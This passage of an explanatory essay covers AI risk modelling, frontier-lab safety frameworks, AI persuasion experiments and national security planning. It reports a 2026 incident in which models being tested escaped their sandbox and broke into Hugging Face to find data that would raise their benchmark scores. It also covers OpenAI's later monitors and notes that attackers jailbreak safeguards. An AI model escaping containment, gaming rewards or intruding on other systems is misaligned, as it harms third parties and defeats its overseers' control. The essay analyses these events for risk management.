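The inputs may also rise together. Suppose the number of attackers is equally likely to be 20 or 100, and the chance of success 2% or 6%. If the two are independent, the average loss is $120 million. If the two higher values always occur together, it is $160 million. Such a link is plausible because easier attacks attract more criminals. The simulation partly allows for such links by using one expert's answers at a time and the same level of AI ability throughout, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't directly model how the chance of success affects the number of attackers.

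### Quantities before probabilities

Murray and colleagues suggest looking for the input whose uncertainty most raises the upper bound, and for the disagreement between experts that most affects the total. They expect this to lead first to quantities, such as the number of attackers, because quantities have no fixed maximum, while probabilities can't exceed 100%. Consistent with this, the human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

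The argument works well for a stage that already succeeds 80% of the time, since even a perfect AI could raise its chance of success by only a quarter. It is weaker for a whole attack that succeeds 2% of the time, because that chance could still rise 50-fold.

The simulated specialists' estimates for small-firm ransomware show the difference. Each cell below gives the most likely value, then the 5th to 95th percentile range. The last column shows the top of the October 2025 range divided by the most likely value.

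| Input | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves all benchmark tasks | Top of range ÷ most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) | 4.8 |
| Attempts per group | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) | 2.7 |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) | 9.3 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) | 2.6 |
| Total yearly loss | $103m ($9m to $1.75bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) | 17 |

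The overall chance of success has the widest upper range, even though it is a probability, but for each individual stage of the attack, the top of the range is less than twice the most likely value. An analyst who treats the chance of success as a single input would therefore rank it first, while one who lists the stages separately would rank the number of criminal groups first. The ranking depends partly on how the analyst divides the model, which is a good reason to test related inputs together before deciding what to research.

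The $103 million in the table and the $102 million estimated without AI were calculated differently, so their similarity doesn't show that AI had no effect. The first is the most likely result of a simulation with a long upper tail, and the second comes from multiplying best guesses. The simulation's average is much more sensitive to the tail than its most likely result is. AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so the column for an AI that solves all the tasks is probably a closer match for current AI.

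### Dangers outside the nine scenarios

A planner who studies the right input in all nine models could still miss an attack that none of them includes. Murray and colleagues accept that their selection favours attacks that were common in the past. Experts told them that AI could lead to new attackers striking new targets in new ways. Murray and colleagues reply that such attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, the period their models cover.

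In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to cover many more routes to harm. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to trace how a series of failures could damage a reactor. In the AI version, assessors consider what a system can do, what it knows, and what its tools and access allow, then trace how each of these could lead to harm, including indirect harm that spreads from one part of society to another.

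Assessors put likelihood and severity into broad bands, which can each span a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Broad bands are reasonable where there is little data, but they make close choices difficult. If an attack would cost $1 billion and its yearly chance is in a band from 1% to 10%, the expected yearly loss is between $10 million and $100 million. A defence that halved the risk for $20 million a year would be worth buying near the top of the band but not near the bottom.

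Murray and colleagues grant that this approach is systematic but object that it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues, by contrast, complain that in much current practice assessors test a few familiar dangers without recording why they left out the rest. Both objections are fair. A broad assessment is better for finding neglected dangers, and a detailed model is better for choosing between defences against a known danger.

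Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that the list of possible outcomes is unknown. They warn against the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has happened before. They propose that one team write detailed stories about catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently of the first team, estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. A US terrorism insurance programme already does something similar, asking insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional radioactive bomb in Atlanta.

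Each story moves an event from the unimagined to the imagined, where analysts can include it in their estimates. Carpenter and colleagues calculate how much an analyst who doesn't speculate would miss on average:

missed yearly loss = (1 − π) × λ × ξ

Here λ is the number of such events expected per year, ξ is the average loss from one, and π is the chance that the analyst would think of the event anyway. If an event happens once every 50 years on average and costs $10 billion, its expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of it would miss $150 million of that a year on average, which is more than the whole no-AI estimate for small-firm ransomware.

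The calculation assumes that the underwriters are right on average, but nobody can check their figures against an event that has never happened. If the true expected loss were $20 million a year, underwriters who put it at $200 million would be wrong by $180 million, while an analyst who ignored the event would be wrong by $20 million. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that underwriters could be too anxious, and suggest that analysing detailed stories can also restrain exaggerated fears.

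Neither approach can estimate risks that nobody has imagined. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend allowing a generous margin for unforeseen risks. Carpenter and colleagues concede that unimagined events remain undetected, and add that people who have speculated a lot may become too sure they have thought of everything.

Planners can combine the approaches, using stories to find new scenarios and numerical models to estimate them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are necessary, because decisions about trade-offs require estimates, and estimates made without scenarios give an incomplete picture. A new story is most useful to a funder if it points to a different defence. Ten new stories about attacks that good backups would defeat might raise the estimated loss a lot, but they would mostly strengthen the case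 for buying backups.

### How new evidence could change the spending

Murray and colleagues argue that one advantage of numerical models is that events can prove them wrong. If a model predicted that AI would raise losses tenfold, but comparable yearly figures showed no effect, its estimates would need review.

A rise in the number of attacks would be harder to interpret because it could come from more attackers, more attempts per attacker, or both. The cause could change which defence a firm should buy.

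Suppose AI makes familiar attacks more persistent but no more skilful, and each attempt against a firm has an independent 2% chance of success. Patching would halve that chance, while better detection would block the attacker after ten attempts.

| Attempts the attacker would make | Chance of a breach with neither defence | With patching | With detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 18% |
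| 50 | 64% | 39% | 18% |

Patching is better against an attacker who would give up after ten attempts, but detection is much better against one who would try 50 times. The better choice changes at about 20 attempts. The number of attempts per attacker was not the most influential input in any of the nine models, but the choice of which defence to buy here would depend on it. If every attempt relied on the same flaw, the attempts would not be independent, and fixing that flaw would be the better defence however often the attacker tried.

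Counts of software flaws also need careful reading. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers using AI raise the number of flaws recorded in a year from 50,000 to 100,000, while the share that attackers exploit stays at 2%.

Even if the share of flaws exploited held steady, risk could rise because the number exploited would double from 1,000 to 2,000. That could increase both the number of attempts and the chance of success. The count wouldn't measure either input directly, because attackers may use one flaw against a single firm and another against thousands.

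Patching the right flaws quickly would then matter more than trying to fix everything at once. Attackers would exploit only 2% of the recorded flaws, so a firm with limited staff should start with the exploited ones that affect its own systems. That urgent work might still have doubled, so a firm that fixed the same number of exploited flaws as the year before could fall behind.

The nine models leave out any such change in defences because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. If firms also used AI to patch more quickly, the models' estimates of the rise in losses would be too high.

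The case for controlling access to AI models depends on where attackers get their AI. The nine models assume that attackers can get all the AI help they want, either by getting round the safeguards on closed models or by modifying open ones. Murray and colleagues left out the chance that safeguards would stop an attacker because recent reports showed that people could still jailbreak even the most advanced models. AI companies could strengthen those safeguards, but that would not stop criminals from running open models themselves. In the earlier example with 100 attackers, access controls saved more than patching because they stopped all 80 of the extra attackers. If 40 of those used open models, the controls would save only $40 million, compared with $50 million for patching. The controls would be the better purchase only if they stopped more than 62.5% of the extra attackers.

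A government choosing between these two programmes should therefore find out what share of attackers rely on open models. A better estimate of the loss per attack would be less useful, because it would change the savings from both programmes in the same proportion.

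## How AI companies decide which dangers to track

The companies that build AI models decide which dangerous abilities to test for before release, and many publish these choices in a safety framework. A danger listed in the framework gets its own evaluations and a threshold that can delay a release, while the company handles other dangers through its ordinary usage rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the criteria a danger must meet to be listed.

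### OpenAI's five criteria

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria in the table. The first two columns summarise the framework. The last two suggest an assumption behind each criterion and what could prove it wrong.

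| Criterion | What it requires | Assumption behind it | Evidence against the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Analysts can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm | The company can think of the important pathways | A serious incident follows a route that nobody had described |
| Measurable | Evaluations closely track the potential for the harm | Models that score higher are more dangerous | Models pass the test, but people who use them do no better in practice |
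| Severe | A plausible scenario reaches the threshold for severe harm | Deaths, injuries and dollars capture the harms that matter | A political harm causes lasting damage but few deaths or measurable losses |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that attacker | Analysts know what people could already do | A control group with only the internet does just as well |
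| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it | Society will correct slower harms in time | A slow harm continues even though remedies exist |

Three categories met OpenAI's criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented danger, so it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified those safeguards.

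Five more capabilities are Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but does not yet track in the same way. These are acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming on tests, self-replicating, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI used to track nuclear weapons risk but moved it to this group, partly because nobody can fully study the development of these weapons without classified information. A company can therefore stop tracking a danger because it is hard to measure, even if the danger is no smaller than before.

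OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. It explained that the risks did not fit the criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It continued to ban the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and to investigate covert influence operations. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change as a sign that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed to meet, but it referred to its definition of severe harm.

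A risk has to meet all five criteria for OpenAI to track it, so research on persuasion would affect OpenAI's decision only if it addressed the criterion that persuasion fails. If persuasion fails only on severity, for example, better evidence about the other four could make people more worried without changing persuasion's category.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European rules. It includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, so persuasion counts as a tracked danger there but not in the Preparedness Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

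### Other companies and the 2025 evaluation

Google DeepMind organises its framework around critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protection. A September 2025 update (Google DeepMind, 2025) sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. It also described a broader assessment in which staff look for risks systematically and decide explicitly whether each is acceptable. The update added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. In April 2026, version 3.1 added further thresholds, called tracked capability levels, in some domains.

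*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025. The SaferAI team scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The last column below shows what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found among the 12.

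| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk identification has the lowest median score. It includes risk modelling, which means working out how a danger would turn into harm. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, because they focused on predefined categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a limit, an outsider can't tell whether a company left out a danger because it was small or because the company was willing to accept it.

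OpenAI's process shows how a fixed list of dangers can limit the search for new ones. OpenAI requires a plausible pathway to harm before it tracks a danger, but it maintains detailed threat models for the categories it already tracks. An equally detailed model of an untracked danger might reveal a pathway that the first, quicker look missed. Research Categories partly address this, since OpenAI promises to develop their threat models further, but a danger has to attract attention before it can become a Research Category.

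Anthropic's first place doesn't show that it chose the right dangers. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Their benchmark also comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped write the evaluation. The scores therefore measure how closely a framework matches that proposal, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. The finding about unknown risks depends less on the weights, because most companies scored almost nothing on that criterion.

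Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies could weaken their standards together if they measure risk against what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows a limited version of this. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. It must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of its least careful competitor, but still lets it lower them somewhat.

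### How persuasive AI is in experiments

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger before the strongest evidence of AI's ability to persuade appeared. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Participants then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, typically lasting 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

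The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI reduced its lead over them but didn't remove it.

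The AI's lead in persuasion disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, which cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so the AI's advantage seems to come largely from the amount of information it can supply.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

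Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

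Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have a persuasive conversation. A hypothetical referendum shows why reach matters. Suppose a proposal is heading for defeat by 51% to 49%, so its supporters need to convert just over 1% of voters. If each open conversation has a 21-point effect, they need to reach about one voter in 20 shortly before the vote. If covert persuasion has a one-point effect, reaching every voter would barely be enough.

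Evidence from outside experiments supports the same conclusion so far. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that nobody has found large effects in the real world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models. The lack of such findings is useful evidence but not conclusive, because a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect.

### Would the results change the category?

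To meet OpenAI's measurable criterion, a persuasion score must track harm in ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues show that researchers can measure persuasion in a conversation quite precisely, but the eight-week experiment suggests that such a score may not track that harm.

The case for calling persuasion net new has become stronger. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that current models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. AI systems could also cost far less than human canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues paid theirs £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation, and an AI system could hold the same conversation for a small fraction of that. But cheaper conversations meet the criterion only if they could lead to severe harm.

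The fading effects suggest that much of the damage to public opinion would be reversible, which counts against tracking persuasion under the last criterion. This applies less to elections, because a voter who returns to their old view ten months later has already voted.

Severity is the main obstacle to tracking persuasion, and neither experiment tested it. Even if AI could reliably swing an election, OpenAI's definition would count this as severe harm only if it led to thousands of deaths or injuries, or enormous economic losses. In the MIT survey, by contrast, a global collapse of democracy counted as a catastrophe. If OpenAI adopted a similar definition, the size and reach of AI's persuasive effects could decide whether it tracked persuasion. Under the current definition they probably can't, so a better experiment might change the estimate of the risk without changing how OpenAI categorizes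 it.

One exception is OpenAI's research category for long-range autonomy, which includes AI that deceives or manipulates people as part of a cyberattack. Persuasion can matter in such an attack even if it never changes an election, because the attacker may need to convince only one employee.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Testing for dangerous abilities also assumes that the tests themselves are safe. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cybersecurity tasks. The models got out of their sandbox, an isolated software environment, and broke into Hugging Face to look for data that would improve their scores.

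Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to news reports that the models had "gone rogue". She argued that the cause was a faulty reward for a task that people had assigned, and that few people understood the limits of sandboxes. The sandbox failed under either explanation, but the cause affects which remedy to choose. Better rewards would make models less likely to attempt a break-in, while better containment would also protect against models that someone had deliberately set to attack.

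The value-of-information calculations for the invented funder assumed that learning a fact does no harm. In this case, a test meant to measure a danger caused an attack on another company. A company deciding whether to run such a test should therefore weigh the chance of an escape against the value of what it would learn.

OpenAI had anticipated some of this. It warned in its framework's description of the High cyber threshold that models able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its ability to manage every other risk. But the framework required safeguards against misaligned models only before large-scale internal deployment. The rule about halting development did not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had rated the model High, not Critical.

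That rule did matter for a different model a few weeks later. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. The company tightened security, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused any activity with the model that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

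The halt was partial, and OpenAI was working out the conditions for ending it as it went along. In 2025 the company had said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. On 18 August, OpenAI was still planning a revision to cover its new safeguards. The threshold worked as a signpost, showing OpenAI when to act, but the company had not prepared its full response.

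### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a form of training that rewards successful attempts) for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold. It also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and its own networks.

The announcement shows that OpenAI had ranked its own activities by risk and concentrated its monitoring on the two it considered most dangerous, the internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning. The break-in began in an evaluation, which was neither of these. OpenAI then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Automated detectors now examine a model's internal activity and send suspicious cases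 to more powerful systems, which review the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false.

OpenAI later replayed the July incident with its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though OpenAI built the monitors after learning what that incident looked like.

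Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Whether it is worth paying for depends on how likely a sandbox is to fail. As an invented example, suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on the monitored work and $200 million on monitoring. If a serious escape would cause $5 billion of damage and monitoring would prevent 80% of that, the switching value, at which monitoring breaks even, is a 5% yearly chance of escape. A company that trusted its sandbox could reasonably have estimated a lower chance and declined to pay, so a change in the containment assumption could alter its budget. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom, who thought the effort looked genuine but that market pressure would affect how long it lasted.

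The first round of fixes did not prevent a second failure. On 20 September a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept some connections open after July for services such as logging and authentication. OpenAI then had AI agents attack these services, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

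OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, no longer assumes that a sandbox is enough. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI had called these an "aspirational north star" in September because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

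The Preparedness Framework had not specified that OpenAI would respond to an escape during testing by pausing training, extending monitoring or cutting off internet access. In the framework, OpenAI promised to check the evidence and review whether its safeguards were sufficient if they were not working as expected. OpenAI did make substantial changes, but before July an outsider could not have predicted them or judged whether the company was keeping a promise.

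OpenAI has since proposed thresholds based on a model's general capability rather than on a list of dangers. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass one of these thresholds. At the first, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model. This approach could catch a danger that no category covers, but it relies heavily on how capability is measured. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

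## National security strategy under rival views of AI

Governments commit money to defence programmes years in advance, but experts still disagree about what kind of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs, organised its May 2026 report *Converging Risks* around this disagreement.

More than 300 people from government, AI companies, universities, funders and civil society groups attended the workshops behind the report. The Federation of American Scientists held six roundtables between 2025 and 2026, on nuclear command systems, biosecurity, cybersecurity, military uses of AI, AGI, and the connections between these subjects. Its partner, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, paid for the work. The project took 18 months, according to an announcement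 by the federation (2026). The organisers did not seek a consensus, so the report is better evidence of which views exist than of how many experts hold each one.

### Three views of AI

| View | Main assumption | Risks it puts first | Policies that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | AI is useful for some tasks, but its limits will persist and its promoters exaggerate | Premature deployment, fraud, wasted investment, distracted officials | Careful purchasing, limits on unsuitable uses, resistance to hype |
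| Normal technology | AI is powerful but will change society over decades, as electricity did | Unreliable AI in critical work, people trusting it too much, less skilled attackers gaining new abilities | Testing before high-stakes use, trained staff, human control |
| Autonomous power | AI could far surpass people within years and become an actor in its own right | Loss of control, concentration of power, possibly extinction | Tracking how far AI automates AI research, securing models, controlling computing power, planning for emergencies |

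The views differ most basically on who or what acts. On the mirage view, only people and institutions act. On the normal technology view, the actor is usually a person or organisation using AI, and on the autonomous power view it may be the AI system itself. Supporters of these views also rely on different evidence. Some project trends in test scores, some look at failures in real use, and some use thought experiments because they think direct evidence of the worst dangers would come too late.

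The mirage view's claim that AI's limits will persist has held up poorly, since AI has now settled several famous mathematical conjectures. Its warnings about fraud and wasted investment could still be right, because people can overpay for a technology that works. The federation's analysis mostly uses the other two views, on the grounds that they make the global risks easiest to see.

It finds three policies that people with any of the views could support: better testing, more openness about what AI systems can do, and government staff who understand those systems. This agreement may be limited. Someone who thinks AI is a mirage wants tests that expose false claims, while someone who fears autonomous systems wants tests that detect deception or resistance to shutdown. A testing budget would have to be divided between these two kinds of tests.

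### Five questions for one policy

The federation proposes five questions to bring out the assumptions behind a policy. The table applies them to the federation's own suggestion that vetted defenders get early access to an AI model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The answers are illustrative.

| Question | Answer for early access |
|---|---|
| Who or what is the relevant actor? | Human attackers and defenders, both using AI |
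| What arguments, evidence and historical comparisons does the policy rely on? | The same model helps both sides, so a head start lets defenders fix flaws first. Security researchers often give software makers time to fix a flaw before publishing it |
| What risk or opportunity does it focus on? | Attacks on critical infrastructure, and the chance to repair it |
| What evidence would challenge or support the claimed risk or opportunity? | The case is weaker if attackers already have an equally capable open model, or if defenders don't install the fixes |
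| Will the evidence arrive in time, and can anyone speed it up? | Probably, if officials count repairs and test open models during the head start |

In an invented example, if the head start lasts 12 weeks and defenders repair 5% of the vulnerable systems each week, they will have repaired 60% by the general release. If an equally capable open model appears after three weeks, they will have repaired only 15% when attackers get the same help. Officials would see this and could end the restriction early, since it would mostly be delaying legitimate users. The federation recommends regular reviews of such limits.

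The fifth question is much harder to answer for loss of control, because the clearest evidence might be the disaster itself. The federation calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments risk committing to a poor policy if they act early and being unable to reverse the harm if they wait.

The last two questions closely resemble the signposts and warning times in Assumption-Based Planning. But none of the five questions covers what a policy would cost, how much of the risk it would remove, or what else the money could buy. A government could have evidence that a danger exists and still be unable to choose between two responses. A useful sixth question would cover the switching value of each disputed assumption, which is the value at which the preferred policy would change.

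### Five pillars without a ranking

The federation's recommendations consist of five "pillars" and a foundation of government expertise. The pillars are measurement and early warning, controls on models and computing power, rules for using AI in institutions, technology that favours defenders, and resilience for when prevention fails.

The federation does not rank the five pillars. It describes them as mutually dependent and tells governments not to treat them as a sequence. Only the foundation has a clear priority, because agencies without technical staff could not carry out the rest. The conclusion has a section on where reducing risk is most tractable, but it names the foundation and all five pillars. The federation leaves open how much money the work needs, among other questions.

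The paper says that the value of each pillar depends on which view of AI is right, and that early warnings could justify shifting priorities among the pillars. This could be the start of a ranking, but the paper doesn't specify which indicators should trigger action. It warns of "dashboard theater", in which officials collect indicators that don't lead to any decision, and its own list would have this problem until someone attached a response to each indicator.

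### Robust Decision Making

A government that can't agree on the odds of the three views can still test its plans against all of them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for this called Robust Decision Making (RDM). An RDM analyst starts with a plan and looks for futures in which it fails, whereas a conventional analyst predicts the future and then recommends the best plan for it. RAND used the method's four steps to help a water agency in Southern California reconsider a 25-year plan that had ignored climate change.

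1. Frame the decision. The agency's managers and constituents discussed their goals, the main uncertainties and the actions available. RAND built a computer model to link these actions to their results.
2. Run the strategies through many futures. The analysts tested the existing plan in 200 cases, with different assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out its plan.
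3. Find the conditions in which each strategy fails. The agency counted a case as a failure if costs were at least 20% above the original best estimate, which happened in nearly 120 of the 200 cases. The main cause was a combination of three conditions: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water.
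4. Compare the trade-offs. The analysts compared the original plan with alternatives that had fewer failures but were harder to carry out. If none is satisfactory, the process returns to the first step.

None of the three conditions alone would have caused the high costs, so an analyst who varied them one at a time could have declared the plan safe.

Making the plan adaptive improved it the most. The agency would take the same early actions but check the gap between supply and demand every five years and respond if it grew too large. This reduced the failures from nearly 120 to about 30. The agency also chose to expand water recycling and store more water in wet years for use in dry ones, which reduced the failures to 25. Adding every proposed measure would have prevented almost all the failures but would have been harder.

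These counts are not probabilities. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 cases has a 60% chance of failing only if the cases represent the true odds. If the analysts had included more dry futures, the count would have been higher.

In a second case, the method reversed a conclusion. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would otherwise pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 inputs and found that the two that mattered most were the amount Congress would pay and the chance of an attack causing losses above $40 billion. At almost any level of compensation above zero, the guarantee would save taxpayers money. The agencies' conclusion therefore depended on their assumption about Congress,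 which many people considered unrealistic.

RDM is harder to apply to AI strategy than to water planning. Water planners know roughly how rainfall becomes supply, but nobody has a reliable model of how a national AI policy would affect the outcome. Still, Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim of RDM as better decisions rather than better predictions, and even a rough table can help with a decision by showing what it depends on.

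### Regret

Regret is how much worse a strategy does than the best strategy available in the same future:

regret of a strategy in a future = best result in that future − the strategy's result

Suppose a government can afford only one of three strategies. Deployment rules control how institutions buy, test and use AI. Frontier controls restrict and secure the most capable models. Resilience pays for backups, disease surveillance and emergency plans. The numbers in the table are invented. Higher results are better, and regret is in brackets.

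| Strategy | Mirage | Normal technology | Autonomous power | Average result | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment rules | 30 (0) | 60 (0) | 0 (90) | 30 | 90 |
| Frontier controls | −20 (50) | 50 (10) | 90 (0) | 40 | 50 |
| Resilience | 10 (20) | 40 (20) | 60 (30) | 36.7 | 30 |

If the three views are equally likely, a government that wants the highest expected result should choose frontier controls. Resilience isn't the best strategy under any view, but it has the smallest maximum regret, so a government that most wants to avoid a large mistake should choose it.

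"No regrets" can also mean two different things in the table. The federation calls basic cybersecurity and recovery planning "no-regrets investments", meaning that they are worth having whatever happens. Resilience meets that standard here because its result is positive under every view. But its regret is at least 20 under every view, because some other strategy would have done better. If there is money for only one strategy, a positive result is not enough reason to choose resilience.

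Choosing by worst regret requires no probabilities, but the result depends heavily on which views are in the table. If the government rules out the mirage view, the worst regret of frontier controls falls from 50 to 10. Frontier controls then do better than resilience under both remaining views, so there is no reason to choose resilience. The choice between frontier controls and deployment rules switches when the chance that the autonomous power view is right crosses 10%. Deciding whether to keep the mirage view can therefore matter more than refining the odds of the other two.

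Adding a strategy that nobody would choose can also change which strategy has the smallest worst regret. Suppose a fourth option has a result of 130 under autonomous power but −200 under both other views. It raises the best available result under autonomous power from 90 to 130. The worst regret of resilience then rises from 30 to 70, while that of frontier controls stays at 50, so frontier controls now have the smallest. An analyst should check for this before recommending a strategy on regret alone.

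The government might also start with deployment rules and switch to frontier controls if evidence for autonomous power appears. Suppose the evidence would arrive in time with probability t, and a timely switch would achieve the full 90. With the three views equally likely, the average result is:

(30 + 60 + 90t) / 3 = 30 + 30t

This is higher than the 40 from frontier controls if t is above one third. The answer to the federation's fifth question, whether evidence will arrive in time, can therefore determine which strategy to start with. If switching cost money or took years, the chance of timely warning would have to be higher.

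### Assume the worst or ride it out

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that national security leaders seldom get to choose their priorities. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine all overturned the plans of American presidents. Officials could see many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult events those trends might cause. Chorev and Predd want the US government to prepare now for AI crises that could happen this decade, whether or not its leaders expect AI to progress quickly.

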